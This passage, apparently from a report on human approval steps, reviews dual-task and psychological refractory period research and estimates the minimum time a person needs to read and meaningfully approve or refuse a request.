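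Real curves bend more gradually because the stages vary in length from trial to trial. If selecting the first response takes 100 ms on half the trials and 300 ms on the other half, the average is still 200 ms. But at an SOA of 200 ms, the second reaction time is 400 ms on the quick trials and 500 ms on the slow ones, averaging 450 ms. Averages like those in Hirsch and colleagues' experiment can therefore fall less steeply than the model predicts for a single trial.

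### Testing the model by lengthening each stage

The model's predictions depend on which stage of which task takes longer. Pashler explains them by comparing the two tasks to two customers at a bank with only one teller, who represents response selection.

| Stage that takes longer | First response | Second response, short SOA | Second response, long SOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception or selection, first task | Later | Later by the same amount | No change |
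| Execution, first task | Later | No change | No change |
| Perception, second task | No change | Little or no change | Later |
| Selection or execution, second task | No change | Later | Later by the same amount |

If people can select only one response at a time, slowing the first selection should delay both responses. Experimenters tested this by giving people more alternatives in the first task, which makes selection slower. Karlin and Kestenbaum (1968) and Smith (1969) found that both responses slowed when the second stimulus came soon after the first. Pashler warns that extra alternatives also give people more to prepare, so this is not an ideal test.

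Carrying out the first response does little to delay the second. Pashler and Christian had people answer the first signal with either one key press or a sequence of three. The sequence took about 489 ms longer to complete, but it delayed the spoken response to the second signal by only 64 ms. This delay was still longer than the bottleneck model predicts, perhaps because people sometimes had to correct the sequence, which would occupy the bottleneck again.

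While the teller is busy, the second customer can fill in a form slowly without losing any time. The corresponding experiment dims the second signal so that it takes longer to perceive. In the worked example, an extra 50 ms of perception raises the second reaction time from 400 to 450 ms at a long SOA but leaves it at 600 ms when the signals arrive at the same time. Several experiments found that dimming the signal had less effect at short SOAs. This smaller effect is the model's most distinctive prediction, because one would normally expect competition to slow a harder task more.

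Extra time spent choosing the second response adds fully to the second reaction time, regardless of how soon the second stimulus follows the first. McCann and Johnston had people press keys according to the size of a shape. When the sizes did not match the order of the keys, the second response took about 60 ms longer, whether the interval between the stimuli was short or long.

The model also explains why a slow first response tends to precede a slow second one. When the SOA is short, any extra time spent on the first selection also delays the second. Pashler reports strong correlations between the two response times, which weakened as the SOA increased.

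### Which mental steps have to wait

Other mental steps besides response selection also have to wait. In an experiment by Carrier and Pashler, the second task was to recall a word from a memorised pair. Less familiar pairs took longer, and the extra time was the same at every SOA, which suggests that recall could not begin until the first response had been selected. Other experiments gave the same result for mentally rotating a letter and for judging which of two boxes was wider when the difference was very small.

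Easier kinds of perception can overlap with selection. In one experiment, people pressed a button in response to a tone and also looked for a green T among green Os and red Ts. The display appeared only briefly before a pattern covered it. People searched almost as accurately at short SOAs as when the two tasks were far apart. If they had been unable to search while choosing the button, they would have missed many targets at short SOAs.

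Someone busy with one approval can therefore probably notice a new request and recognise familiar symbols in it. Remembering who is allowed to do what, or comparing two similar figures, is more likely to wait until the first decision is over.

The bottleneck remains even when both decisions use the same rule. Pashler had people answer runs of ten letters with key presses, and the rule linking letters to keys never changed. In one condition, people could see the next letter before they had answered the current one. This preview made them faster, and letters that were harder to perceive no longer slowed them down. Responses that were harder to select still slowed them down, so people were selecting only one response at a time.

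Switching tasks adds a further delay. Hirsch and colleagues found that the second response took 118 ms longer when the second task differed from the first (1,167 against 1,049 ms), and errors rose from 5.5 to 8.5 per cent. The added delay was about the same at every SOA, so people evidently did not prepare for the new task while waiting for the bottleneck to clear.

### Uncertainty about when the second signal will come

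Some early researchers thought that the second response was slow because people did not know when its signal would appear. If so, the delay should disappear when the second signal always follows the first by the same interval. The delay should remain when people can ignore the first signal, because the timing of the second signal is just as uncertain.

In choice tasks, the results contradict both predictions. Bertelson kept the time between the onsets of the two signals constant for a whole block of trials and still found a substantial delay in the second response, only slightly smaller than when the order of the signals varied at random. When Pashler and Johnston showed people a first signal that needed no response, the second response slowed very little.

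Simple reactions depend heavily on knowing when to expect the signal. Davis found in 1959 that, in these reactions, a first signal could slow the response to a second just as much whether or not people had to respond to the first. Telford's original results came from simple reactions, so they may have had a different cause from the delay in choice tasks.

### A limit on movement

McCann and Johnston's constant 60 ms, and similar results from other experiments, rule out a limit on starting or carrying out two movements at once as the main explanation. If people could select two responses at once but had to make the movements one at a time, the second response would be selected early and then have to wait. Making it harder to select would add little or nothing to the response time at short SOAs, because the extra work would fit into the waiting time.

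Movement can still add to the delay. When people pressed a sequence of keys with one hand, they almost always finished it before pressing a key with the other hand. *Motor Limitation in Dual-Task Processing Under Ballistic Movement Conditions* varied the duration of the first movement, found that the second reaction time increased with it, and concluded that execution can be part of the bottleneck. That conclusion conflicts with the strict version of the model, but the effect matters less for a single key press because the movement is short.

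Withholding a response can also delay the next one. In experiments from the 1960s, the first task was go/no-go and the second was a choice. The second response was slower after a "go" signal, but on average it was also slow after a "no-go" signal. Some people consistently slowed about equally after both signals, while others hardly slowed after "no-go". For some people, deciding not to act may occupy the bottleneck just as selecting a movement does. An approval step that treats silence as a refusal may not leave the person free for the next decision.

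### Shared capacity

The most serious rival to the bottleneck model is capacity sharing. In this account, people can select two responses at the same time, but each selection is slower because the two tasks share a limited mental capacity.

The two theories can predict the same second reaction time. For example, suppose both signals arrive at the same time and each selection needs 200 ms at full capacity. Once one selection finishes, the other gets all the capacity.

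| Capacity given to the first task | First reaction time | Second reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 400 ms | 600 ms |
| 80 per cent | 450 ms | 600 ms |
| 50 per cent | 600 ms | 600 ms |

The second reaction time is 600 ms in every case, because the two selections together always need 400 ms of full capacity. Only the first reaction time shows whether people share capacity between the two selections. Most experimenters tell people to answer the first signal as fast as possible, which gives them a reason to devote all their capacity to it, so the results look like a bottleneck whether or not one exists.

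Pashler therefore asked people to give two choice tasks equal importance. The signals came together or up to a second apart, and either could come first. If people shared their capacity between simultaneous signals, they should often have finished both tasks at about the same time, both late. Most people clearly answered one signal and then the other. Some produced both responses together, but the interval between the responses was so regular that they had probably selected one after the other and held the first back.

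Sigman and Dehaene (2006), in *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*, found much the same when people could not predict which task would come first. People had to decide whether a number was larger or smaller than 45 and whether a tone was high or low, and they could choose which to answer first. When both signals appeared at once, the two responses came within 150 ms of each other on only 0.8 per cent of trials.

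Which task people answered first depended partly on perception. They tended to answer the number first, and answered each task first equally often only when the tone had a head start of about 103 ms. Spelling the number out as a word, which makes it slower to read, reduced this head start by 38 ms. Using numbers close to 45, which makes the comparison harder, did not reliably change it. This fits a queue in which the task perceived first is usually answered first.

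Another result is harder to reconcile with the simple model. When people answered the tone first, they took 1,142 ms to respond to it if the SOA was under 300 ms and 964 ms if it was longer. Capacity sharing predicts this slowing, but Sigman and Dehaene attribute it to an extra step in which people decide the order of the two tasks. That step would also explain why the second reaction time fell with a slope of −1.3, steeper than −1, when the number came second, because at short SOAs the second task had to wait for a slower first task.

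Hirsch and colleagues also found that the first response was about 97 ms slower at the shortest SOA than at the longest. But people made fewer errors in the first task at the shortest SOA (3.8 per cent against 6.0 per cent), so they may have been more careful when a second signal was about to interrupt them. A slower first response is therefore weak evidence for sharing unless accuracy stays the same.

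A third view holds that people could select two responses at once but usually avoid it, because information from one task might leak into the other. *Parallel and serial task processing in the PRP paradigm* describes experiments in which Lehle and Hübner asked people to do two tasks either one at a time or in parallel. The tasks interfered with each other more when people were told to work in parallel, but doing them one at a time took more effort, judging by heart rate and the electrical activity of the skin. People therefore seem to have some control over how they combine tasks, which a fixed bottleneck does not explain.

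When people make two simple choices without much practice, the evidence favours the view that they select one response at a time. It is less clear whether they have to work this way or usually find it best. Experiments that train people for a long time or pay them to overlap the tasks are a stronger test of this.

### Where the second task waits in the brain

Researchers can now follow the two tasks separately with brain scans. In *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* (2025), Yue, Newton and Marois scanned 26 people about every 200 ms, roughly ten times as often as a standard scanner. One task was to look towards one of eight positions depending on which of eight sounds played, and the other was to press one of eight buttons depending on a colour.

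When the second stimulus started 1,500 ms after the first, the second response took 1,072 ms. When it started 300 ms after the first, the second response took 1,607 ms, which is 535 ms longer, while the first response slowed by only 32 ms.

The researchers trained a computer program to tell from the pattern of brain activity which of the eight sounds or colours a person was responding to. This showed them when information about each task appeared in each area. In the auditory cortex, information about a sound appeared on time even when the sound came second. The multiple-demand network is a group of areas at the front and side of the brain that are active in many kinds of difficult task. There, information about the first task appeared on time, but information about the second peaked about 700 ms late. The bottleneck model predicts this pattern if perception takes place in the auditory cortex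 and response selection involves the multiple-demand network.

The reaction times also give a rough estimate of selection time. In the model, the delay equals A₁ + B₁ − A₂ − SOA. Yue and colleagues averaged over both task orders, so the differences in perception time cancel out and the delay equals the average selection time minus the SOA. With a delay of 535 ms and an SOA of 300 ms, selection took about 835 ms, or almost four-fifths of the 1,066 ms people needed for one task alone. This estimate is probably somewhat high, because it includes any time spent switching tasks. Most of the delay that a hard choice adds to the next one therefore comes from making the choice.

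The areas that control hand and eye movements seem to help choose the response as well as carry it out. In the scans, they stayed active for longer when responses were slower, as the multiple-demand network did. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* (Szameitat, Vanloo and Müller, 2016) likewise links the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the front of the brain, to bottlenecks in both selecting and starting responses.

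Faster recording methods show more overlap between the tasks. *Time-Resolved Decoding of Two Processing Chains during Dual-Task Interference* (2015) measured the brain's magnetic fields and found that each task had its own series of processes, which could partly run in parallel. The two series overlapped at first but then moved apart, as the later processes of the first task became shorter and those of the second became longer or started late. Neither a strict queue nor sharing between the tasks would speed up the first task.

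In *Temporal dynamics of dual-task interference in the brain*, people in a driving simulator judged a tone and then changed lanes. When the tone came shortly before the signal to change lanes, brain activity related to the lane change was disrupted from about 250 ms after the signal. According to the study, this suggests that the earliest stages of the two tasks ran partly in parallel.

### Looking at single trials

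The time between the onsets of the two signals (the SOA) is only a rough guide to whether two tasks overlap. With an SOA of 500 ms, a person who selects the first response quickly may be free when the second signal arrives, but on a slower trial the same person is still busy. Hirsch and colleagues therefore used the interval from the first response to the second signal, which is negative when the signal comes before the response.

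This interval predicted the second reaction time much better than the SOA did. Their statistical model accounted for 71 per cent of the variation with the interval and 8 per cent with the SOA. In another set of data, the figures were 75 and 21 per cent. The bottleneck model predicts such an advantage because the second task has to wait for the first selection to end, and the time of the first response indicates that moment better than the time of the first signal does.

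The delay appeared when the second signal came more than about 310 ms before the first response. Hirsch and colleagues conclude that people finish selecting the first response about 300 ms before they make it. The formula suggests a shorter time, because there is no delay if the person finishes perceiving the second signal just as the first selection ends. The 310 ms should therefore cover both perceiving the second signal and executing the first response. If perception takes 100 ms, selection ends only about 210 ms before the response.

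den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026), in *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, went further and estimated the order of mental steps on each trial. They reanalysed electrical recordings from 24 people who identified the colour of a square and then the pitch of a tone. For each task, they found three steps, which they labelled encoding, central and response.

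The same steps occurred whether the SOA was 300 or 1,200 ms. With the long SOA, people nearly always began all three steps of the first task before any step of the second, but with the short SOA, the steps came in six different orders. In one of these, the central step of the second task began before that of the first. People differed in which orders they used most, and the order was related to how fast they made the first response. These differences did not show in the average first reaction time, which was almost the same at both SOAs (567 and 571 ms).

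den Otter and colleagues conclude that there is no fixed architecture for handling two tasks. Their evidence shows that the order varies, but it does not show that two selections ran at the same time. The method estimates when each step begins and not how long it lasts, so in most of the six orders one selection could have finished before the other started. Noisy recordings also make the estimated times uncertain. The results are a stronger argument against a fixed order than against a bottleneck.

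### Braking just after an easy choice

The delay also occurs outside simple laboratory tasks. In *Central interference in driving*, Levy, Pashler and Boer had people follow a car in a simulator and brake as soon as its brake lights came on. Occasionally, the drivers also had to report whether a light or tone had occurred once or twice, either by pressing a key on the steering wheel or by saying "one" or "two". The second task was very easy, and braking is a familiar response.

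According to *'Hands free' isn't mind free* (2006), a press release about the study, the 40 students braked 174 ms later when both signals came together than when they were 350 ms apart. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 16 feet (5 metres) in that time. Braking was just as slow when people heard a tone and answered aloud, although this extra task required neither their eyes nor their hands. Their responses in the counting task changed little with the SOA.

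Hibberd, Jamson and Carsten (2012), in *The existence and impact of the Psychological Refractory Period effect*, repeated the test with 48 drivers and a wider range of SOAs. The extra task was to tell apart two colours, two tones or two vibrations of the steering wheel. Drivers took 1,096 ms to brake when the signals came at the same time. Their braking times fell as the SOA increased to 350 ms, then levelled off. The drop was again 174 ms.

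A slope of exactly −1 would have produced a difference of 350 ms, but the drivers took about half a millisecond longer to brake for each millisecond by which the signals moved closer together. One possible reason is that they had often finished making the extra choice before it could delay braking.

Unlike Levy and colleagues, Hibberd and colleagues found that the type of task mattered:

| Extra task | Braking delay, SOA of 0 compared with 350 ms |
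|---|---|
| See a colour, press a paddle | 291 ms |
| Hear a tone, press a paddle | 257 ms |
| See a colour, answer aloud | 223 ms |
| Feel a vibration, press a paddle | 163 ms |
| Hear a tone, answer aloud | 96 ms |
| Feel a vibration, answer aloud | 95 ms |

Each group had only eight drivers, and each driver completed only four trials at each SOA, so the individual figures are imprecise. The pattern still suggests that competition between the senses or between movements can add to a delay at the central stage.

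Neither simulator reproduces ordinary driving. In the British experiment, half of the extra signals came shortly before the car ahead braked, so drivers could learn to expect the braking. This may be why they braked faster after a long SOA than when they had no extra task. Pressing a brake when a light comes on is also close to a simple reaction, so uncertainty about timing may have caused part of the delay.

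Hibberd and colleagues suggest that cars could hold back messages when the driver is likely to need to brake, such as in heavy traffic or near a junction. Similarly, a system that asks for approvals could avoid showing a prompt just before an urgent alarm. But a 350 ms gap would be enough only after a choice as easy as the one in their study. In the model, the delay lasts until the first selection ends, so a prompt that takes several seconds to decide could delay the response to an alarm for most of that time, unless the person abandons the decision.

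## Whether practice removes the delay

The delay to a second response could come from a fixed limit in the brain, from unfamiliarity with the tasks, or from a cautious habit of finishing one task before starting the next. Training helps separate the first explanation from the other two, because practice should make the tasks familiar and people less cautious but should not remove a fixed limit.

Van Selst, Ruthruff and Johnston (1999), in *Can practice eliminate the psychological refractory period effect?*, trained six people for 36 sessions. The first task was to answer a sound aloud, and the second was to press a key in response to something on a screen. In the first session, the second response came 353 ms late when the signals were close together. By the end of training the delay was about 40 ms, and one of the six no longer showed it.

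The researchers still believed that people were selecting one response at a time. They had made the first judgement harder, the second signal fainter and the second pairing of signals and keys less natural. The effects of these changes at different SOAs fitted the bottleneck model both before and after training. In a 2001 follow-up, Ruthruff, Johnston and Van Selst attributed most of the improvement to faster selection of the first response.

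### How fast selection hides a bottleneck

Shin, Cho and colleagues (2006), in *Is the psychological refractory period effect for ideomotor compatible tasks eliminated*, write the delay that the bottleneck model predicts in terms of the first reaction time:

Delay = RT₁ − C₁ − A₂ − SOA

As before, C₁ is the time to execute the first response and A₂ is the time to perceive the second signal. If the result is negative, there is no delay. The table is based on assumed values of 100 ms each for C₁, A₂ and the time to perceive the first signal, and 50 ms for the SOA.

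| Selecting the first response | First reaction time | Delay to the second response |
|---|---|---|
| 400 ms | 600 ms | 350 ms |
| 200 ms | 400 ms | 150 ms |
| 90 ms | 290 ms | 40 ms |
| 50 ms | 250 ms | 0 ms |

Shortening the selection from 400 to 90 ms is enough to produce a drop like the one Van Selst and colleagues found. In the last row the delay is gone because the first selection ends by the time the second is ready to start. The person still cannot select two responses at once. Psychologists call this a latent bottleneck, and because of it, a missing delay does not prove that two selections ran in parallel.

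Brain recordings also suggest that practice shortens selection. *Localizing practice effects in dual-task performance* used the electrical change that accompanies preparation of one hand to mark when selection ends. After five sessions, people were faster at both tasks, and the tasks interfered less with each other. A shorter central stage explained the reduced interference without assuming that people selected both responses in parallel.

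### The strategic account

David Meyer and David Kieras proposed in the 1990s that the bottleneck is optional. In their theory, a beginner works slowly from remembered instructions. Practice turns the instructions into rules that link each signal directly to an action, and the rules for two tasks can then run at the same time. Some delay may remain because the rules are incomplete, or because the person prefers to postpone one task until the other is safely under way.

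The standard experiment gives the first signal priority, so Meyer and Kieras set five conditions for a fairer test. The two tasks should have equal priority, and people should try to do each one quickly and be free to respond in either order. The tasks should also use different senses and different muscles, and people should have enough practice.

Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, ran this test with Meyer and Kieras among the authors. Eight students heard a low, medium or high tone and said "one", "two" or "three". At the same moment an O appeared in one of three positions, and they pressed the key under the matching finger. They earned a small bonus for each correct response that beat a deadline based on their own earlier times, and lost as much for each error. One student made too many errors for the analysis. The others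 gave these averages:

| Task | Session | Alone | Both together | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, spoken answer | 2 | 604 ms | 725 ms | 121 ms |
| Tone, spoken answer | 5 | 445 ms | 456 ms | 11 ms |
| Position, key press | 2 | 306 ms | 352 ms | 46 ms |
| Position, key press | 5 | 279 ms | 283 ms | 4 ms |

The delays in the fifth session were not statistically significant. By then each student had done each task 2,064 times, far less practice than the people who trained for 36 sessions had.

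A latent bottleneck could still explain the result, since the key presses came about 170 ms before the spoken answers. People may have finished selecting the key before they were ready to select the word. Schumacher and colleagues responded with two more experiments.

In the first of these, the same people did the same tasks but had to answer the tone first, and the O appeared 50 to 1,000 ms after it. Key presses became much slower when the signals were close together, and errors rose from 2.6 to 12 per cent. The researchers concluded that the instructions had produced the delay, but a bottleneck predicts it too. The tone task was slower, so putting it first made the key press wait for a long selection to finish. With a first reaction time of 450 ms and the assumptions of the earlier table, the formula gives a delay of 200 ms.

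The last experiment is harder to explain away. Eleven new people did the tone task together with a version of the key task in which the fingers did not match the positions, so that both tasks took about equally long. After six sessions, doing the tasks together slowed five people by an average of only 14 ms and two others by 51 ms, but it still slowed the remaining four by 171 ms. Schumacher and colleagues attribute the differences to how cautiously people scheduled the tasks. However, people who were slower at the single tasks also tended to be slowed more by combining them, as they would be if a bottleneck remained and they took longer to select each response.

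### Taking away the convenient timing

Hazeltine, Teague and Ivry (2002), in *Simultaneous dual-task performance reveals parallel response selection after practice*, designed a series of experiments in which people would need to make the two selections at the same time. Anderson, Taatgen and Byrne (2005), in *Learning to Achieve Perfect Timesharing*, describe the series in detail. Nine people started with tone and circle tasks much like those of Schumacher and colleagues, and seven of them continued to the later experiments.

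At first, people practised only six of the nine combinations of tone and circle, and the average delay fell from about 50 to about 10 ms. They then did just as well with the three combinations they had not practised, so they had not merely memorised each pair as a single signal with a double response.

Next, the researchers made the circles harder to tell apart, so that the key presses took as long as the spoken answers. Doing both tasks together slowed responses by 19 ms on the tone task and 1 ms on the circle task. In the final experiment, they sometimes presented one signal 50 ms before the other. If the two response selections had avoided interfering only because they happened at slightly different times, this shift should have made them interfere. According to *Dual-task Inference*, a University of Iowa page about this research, the shift changed the time between the two responses but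 not the response times.

Hazeltine and colleagues also ran a simulation to find how long a bottleneck could last without causing longer delays than they had observed. The most plausible length was 20 to 30 ms. They concluded that the trained tasks no longer shared a bottleneck.

### A bottleneck of 50 ms

Anderson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. They used ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking in which central steps take about 50 ms each and can only happen one at a time. Before training, each task takes 13 steps in the model, including recalling the instruction, looking up which finger belongs to the position, pressing the key and checking whether the response was right. Practice merges these steps into a single rule, such as "if the circle is on the left, press with the index finger", so that the central work for each task takes one step.

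Such a short bottleneck rarely causes a delay. Suppose that recognising each signal takes between 65 and 195 ms, with every time in that range equally likely. A task waits only if its signal is recognised less than 50 ms after the other task's signal. This happens on about 31 per cent of trials, and the wait then averages 27 ms, so the average delay across all trials is 0.31 × 27, or about 8.4 ms. In the experiment with the harder circles, the observed delays of 19 and 1 ms average 10 ms.

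The model also predicted that spoken answers would slow by 12 ms when the tone came 50 ms early, and they slowed by 14 ms. It predicted that key presses would slow by 7 ms, but they did not change. Anderson and colleagues show that near-perfect performance is compatible with a bottleneck, though they don't claim that their model is correct in every detail. This part of their argument is convincing because the calculation gives small delays under a wide range of assumptions.

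Tombu and Jolicœur (2004), in *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing*, argued that flaws in the earlier designs may have obscured interference between the tasks. In two experiments that reduced these flaws, they found statistically significant interference even under the five conditions. This counts against the claim that the interference disappears completely, but a statistically significant effect can still be small.

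More training of the same kind may not settle whether practice removes the delay. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance magazine, describes a recent experiment in which people practised two tasks for up to 12 days, responding by hand to the size of a circle and aloud to the pitch of a tone. The more they practised, the faster they completed both tasks without errors, as both theories predict. After this much practice, the theories' predictions differ by perhaps 10 or 20 ms, which matters for theories of the mind but hardly affects how long a person takes to answer two prompts.

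### Paying people to work in parallel

If people do one task at a time out of caution, they should stop doing so when it costs them money. One experiment tested this with 12 people, who pressed one of eight keys depending on which of eight sounds they heard, and said "Bah" or "Koe" depending on whether a disc was red or green. They always had to answer the disc first, even when the sound came 300 ms earlier.

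A person who can work on both tasks at once could start choosing the key during the 300 ms between the sound and the disc. The time from the sound to the key press would then be the same whether or not the sound came first. A person who can select only one response at a time would have to wait for the disc and answer it before choosing the key, so the key press would come 300 ms later when the sound came first. The experimenters explained this to participants with a diagram and paid them 7.8 cents for each correct key press that beat a deadline.

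Key presses still took 208 ms longer when the sound came early, and people made more errors, probably because they rushed to meet the deadline. Eight other people had a longer deadline. They were equally accurate in both conditions, and their key presses took 288 ms longer when the sound came early, close to the 300 ms expected from a bottleneck.

These people had only a few hundred trials of practice, even in a longer version of the experiment. The experimenters also chose unnatural pairings, speech for something seen and key presses for something heard, so that nobody could bypass response selection. The results therefore do not contradict those of Schumacher and colleagues, who paid people for speed but also trained them on easy pairings. The experiment does show that motivation alone does not remove the delay when the tasks are new, as decisions in an approval step often are.

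### Responses that mirror the signal

Psychologists call a task ideomotor compatible when the response closely resembles the signal, such as saying "A" on hearing "A". In 1973 Anthony Greenwald and Harvey Shulman proposed that such a signal triggers its response directly, so that people can do two of these tasks at once without training. In their experiments, people moved a joystick in the direction of an arrow and repeated a spoken letter. The second response came about 100 ms late in one experiment, but the delay disappeared in another, in which the researchers told people that the signals would usually come together.

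Lien, Proctor and Allen could not reproduce this in four experiments published in 2002. Greenwald replied that people had to be told to respond to both signals very fast and at the same time. He found a delay of 43 ms with ordinary instructions and none with instructions that stressed speed. But with the fast instructions, people made more errors when the signals came together (8.5 per cent) than when they were a second apart (about 6 per cent), so the interference may have caused errors instead of delays. Greenwald's software also recorded only one of two simultaneous responses, so people often got no warning when they made a mistake.

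Shin and colleagues repeated the test in three experiments with both kinds of instruction. Stressing speed made people faster and less accurate, but the delay remained. So even these very natural tasks seem to need some response selection, though it is short enough to miss easily.

### Shifting between serial and parallel work

People may shift between working serially and working in parallel depending on the situation, as Fischer and Plessow (2015) argue in *Efficient multitasking*, a review of the debate over which they do.

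Some of their evidence comes from crosstalk, in which the second task affects the first response. In an experiment by Bernhard Hommel, people pressed a left or right key for the colour of a letter, then said "left" or "right" depending on which letter it was. They pressed the key faster when the word named the same side and more slowly when it named the other. The second response must have started to form before people had chosen the first. A bottleneck can still exist if several responses can become active together but only one can be finally chosen at a time.

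Crosstalk also gives people a reason to do two tasks one at a time, because someone who does both at once may answer one signal with the response meant for the other.

Older demonstrations of people doing two tasks at once used continuous activities. In one, skilled pianists played unfamiliar music from a score while repeating speech they heard. In another, two people practised for an hour a day, five days a week, for 17 weeks, until they could read stories while writing down dictated words almost as well as they could do either alone. Critics pointed out that people can switch rapidly between tasks while reading, playing or writing. Choice reactions to simultaneous signals give them less opportunity to switch, so these have become the main test.

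### What people learn besides speed

*How does practice reduce dual-task interference* (2006) compared three explanations for the effect of training. People might combine the two tasks into one, make a task so automatic that it bypasses the bottleneck, or get through the bottleneck faster. Researchers have since added a fourth possibility, that people learn to keep both tasks ready in memory.

In *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice*, a review of 13 studies, Schubert, Kübler and Strobach (2024) argue that practice lets people have the rules for both tasks ready from the start. On their account, an untrained person starts with the rules for one task in mind and has to call up the rules for the other after choosing the first response. A trained person skips that step and can move to the second task sooner, but still chooses the two responses one after the other.

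One of the studies compared three groups who practised each of two tasks equally often over five sessions. The first group did both tasks together, and the second did them in separate blocks. The third did one task per trial in random order, so they had to be ready for either. When all three groups later did both tasks together, the first group's slowdown in the tone task was 21 per cent of the second group's, and the third group's was 29 per cent of the second group's. Practice at being ready for either task therefore brought most of the benefit, even though the third group had never practised the tasks together.

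Part of this skill carries over to other tasks. When the researchers replaced one of the two tasks after training, doing both at once still impaired people who had practised them together less than people who had practised them separately. The impairment was 69 per cent as large with a new visual task and 35 per cent as large with a new tone task. When both tasks were new, the benefit was less clear and showed only in fewer errors. In *Transferability of Dual-Task Coordination Skills after Practice with Changing Component Tasks* (2017), Schubert, Liepelt and colleagues varied the signals and rules throughout 16 training sessions. The advantage then extended to two new tasks, with an impairment 36 per cent as large as that of people who had practised separately.

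People also get better at changing the order of two tasks. In Strobach (2024), *Practice effects on dual-task order coordination and its sequential adjustment*, a tone and a triangle appeared 400 ms apart in random order, and people had to respond to them in the order they appeared. Responses are usually slower when the order differs from the previous trial. This slowdown shrank over four sessions, and it ended up smaller for people who practised both tasks together than for people who practised them separately.

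Assink and Strobach (2026), in *Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination and coordination adjustment*, found a similar reduction when a square or diamond signaled the task order in advance. Changing the order also tends to slow people less just after another change, as if they had adjusted to an unpredictable sequence. Neither study found clear evidence that practice affects this adjustment.

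### Older adults

Practice does not reliably close the gap in delay between older and younger people. In *Can Practice Overcome Age-Related Differences in the Psychological Refractory Period Effect?*, Maquestiaux, Hartley and Bertsch (2004) gave both age groups seven blocks of practice, and the gap grew. They then replaced one of the tasks with a simpler one, which reduced the delay only for the older people. They suggest that older people need a long time to switch tasks, and that this time depends more on how complex the tasks are than on practice.

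Later training studies in the review by Schubert and colleagues found that practice shortened the delay in both younger and older people. Older people often still had a longer delay at the end of training, but after long practice with easy tasks they reached about the same level as younger people. Another study found that older people had trouble even with easy tasks and attributed this to a difference in strategy. Anyone designing an approval step for people of all ages would do better to simplify the decision than to rely on training.

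### Decisions that are new each time

Researchers on both sides agree that training greatly reduces the delay, at least for simple tasks that use different senses and different kinds of response. They disagree about how to explain the few milliseconds that remain. For approvals, this disagreement matters less than whether the improvement depends on repeating the same few decisions.

Practice probably did remove the delay in the experiments. The students tested by Schumacher and colleagues completed 2,064 trials with three tones, so they answered each tone about 688 times. If requests for approval differed in five respects, each with four possible values, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and practising each of them as often would take more than 700,000 trials. People can generalise from one request to another, but then they have to work out the answer, which is the kind of central step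 that practice removed from the tone task. Anderson and colleagues likewise say that their model could in principle reduce any task to direct rules, but that complex tasks would need an overwhelming number of them.

The skill of coordinating two tasks transfers better, but the new tasks in those studies were still simple choices with a few fixed answers. Schubert and colleagues also report that when the individual tasks were difficult, practising them together helped no more than practising them separately, possibly because people cannot hold two demanding sets of rules in memory at once.

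In *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation*, Stefani, Sauter and Mack (2025) gave 13 people up to nine sessions of training with a key-press task and a spoken task, then added a third task with foot pedals. At first they did better than 14 untrained people, but their advantage shrank over the following sessions. Both groups still performed worse when doing several tasks at once.

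*Simultaneous cognitive operations in working memory after dual-task practice* (Oberauer and Kliegl, 2004) provides the best evidence that training helps with more demanding mental work. Six students remembered a number and a position and updated both as instructed. At first, most of them were much slower when the two instructions came together. After 24 sessions, doing both updates took only as long as the slower of the two alone. The students could not have memorised every result as easily as three tones, so parallel work is possible beyond simple reactions. But they had practised the same two kinds of operation throughout.

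A person usually reads two approval requests on the same screen and answers both with the same hand, which breaks one of the conditions Meyer and Kieras set for working in parallel. Each request may also require recalling a rule or comparing figures. An experienced person will recognise familiar requests sooner and move between them more easily. If both requests are unfamiliar, though, the second will probably have to wait for most of the time it takes to decide the first.

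## The least time an approval can take

Someone who decides in advance to press "approve" as soon as a prompt appears is making a simple reaction, which carries no information about the request. An approval means something only if the person could have refused, and the quickest task that clearly allows refusal is a choice between yes and no.

A system could instead treat silence as refusal, as in a go/no-go task. The person then needs only one key, but the system must wait for a deadline before recording a refusal, because a slow approval could still arrive. With a deadline of two seconds, every refusal takes two seconds. A shorter deadline makes refusals quicker but causes more slow approvals to be recorded as refusals.

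### Adding up the parts

The table gives rough minimum times for three tasks. They are based on averages, so many people will need longer.

| Task | Taking in the signal and choosing | Moving to a button | Total | Can the person refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a key at an expected signal | 0.2 s | None | 0.2 s | No |
| Sort a familiar signal into yes or no, with a finger on each key | 0.35 to 0.55 s | None | 0.35 to 0.55 s | Yes |
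| Read a 40-word request, judge it and click a button | 10.1 s to read, 1.35 s to judge | 0.6 s | 12 s | Yes |

In the second row, the lower figure is for alert young adults choosing between two simple signals. The upper figure is the average from the New Zealand letter test, where the answer depended on both colour and shape. Approvals can be this fast only if the person already knows every kind of request that might appear and the right answer to each. Reading takes up most of the 12 seconds in the last row.

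### Reading the request

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with a total of 18,573 participants. On average, adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words per minute, so 40 words take 10.1 seconds. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute, so they take 8 to 14 seconds. Older adults and people reading in a second language are slower.

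The eyes limit reading speed. They stop four or five times a second, and at each stop a reader sees only about seven or eight letters clearly. Brysbaert cites a rough calculation that uses four stops a second and seven letters per stop to get 280 words per minute. An earlier review by Rayner and colleagues concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words per minute without a severe loss of understanding. Even at that speed, 40 words take 2.4 seconds, so a person who approves a new 40-word request in two seconds has almost certainly not read all of it properly.

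Checking a text can take longer than reading it. In the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, students had to find and mark a word near the end of each paragraph that did not fit. Students read 154 words per minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At those speeds, 40 words take 16 to 18 seconds. The psychologist Miles Tinker objected to tests like this because the misfit words seemed too hard to notice in normal reading. That difficulty is a reason to take the slower figures seriously for approvals, since a dangerous request may also look normal except for one detail.

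Refusing can take less reading than approving. Someone who sees a forbidden recipient in the fifth word can refuse immediately, while someone who approves has to read all 40 words first. This could offset the effect Hyman found with lamps, where people were slower to give the rare answer.

### Moving to the button

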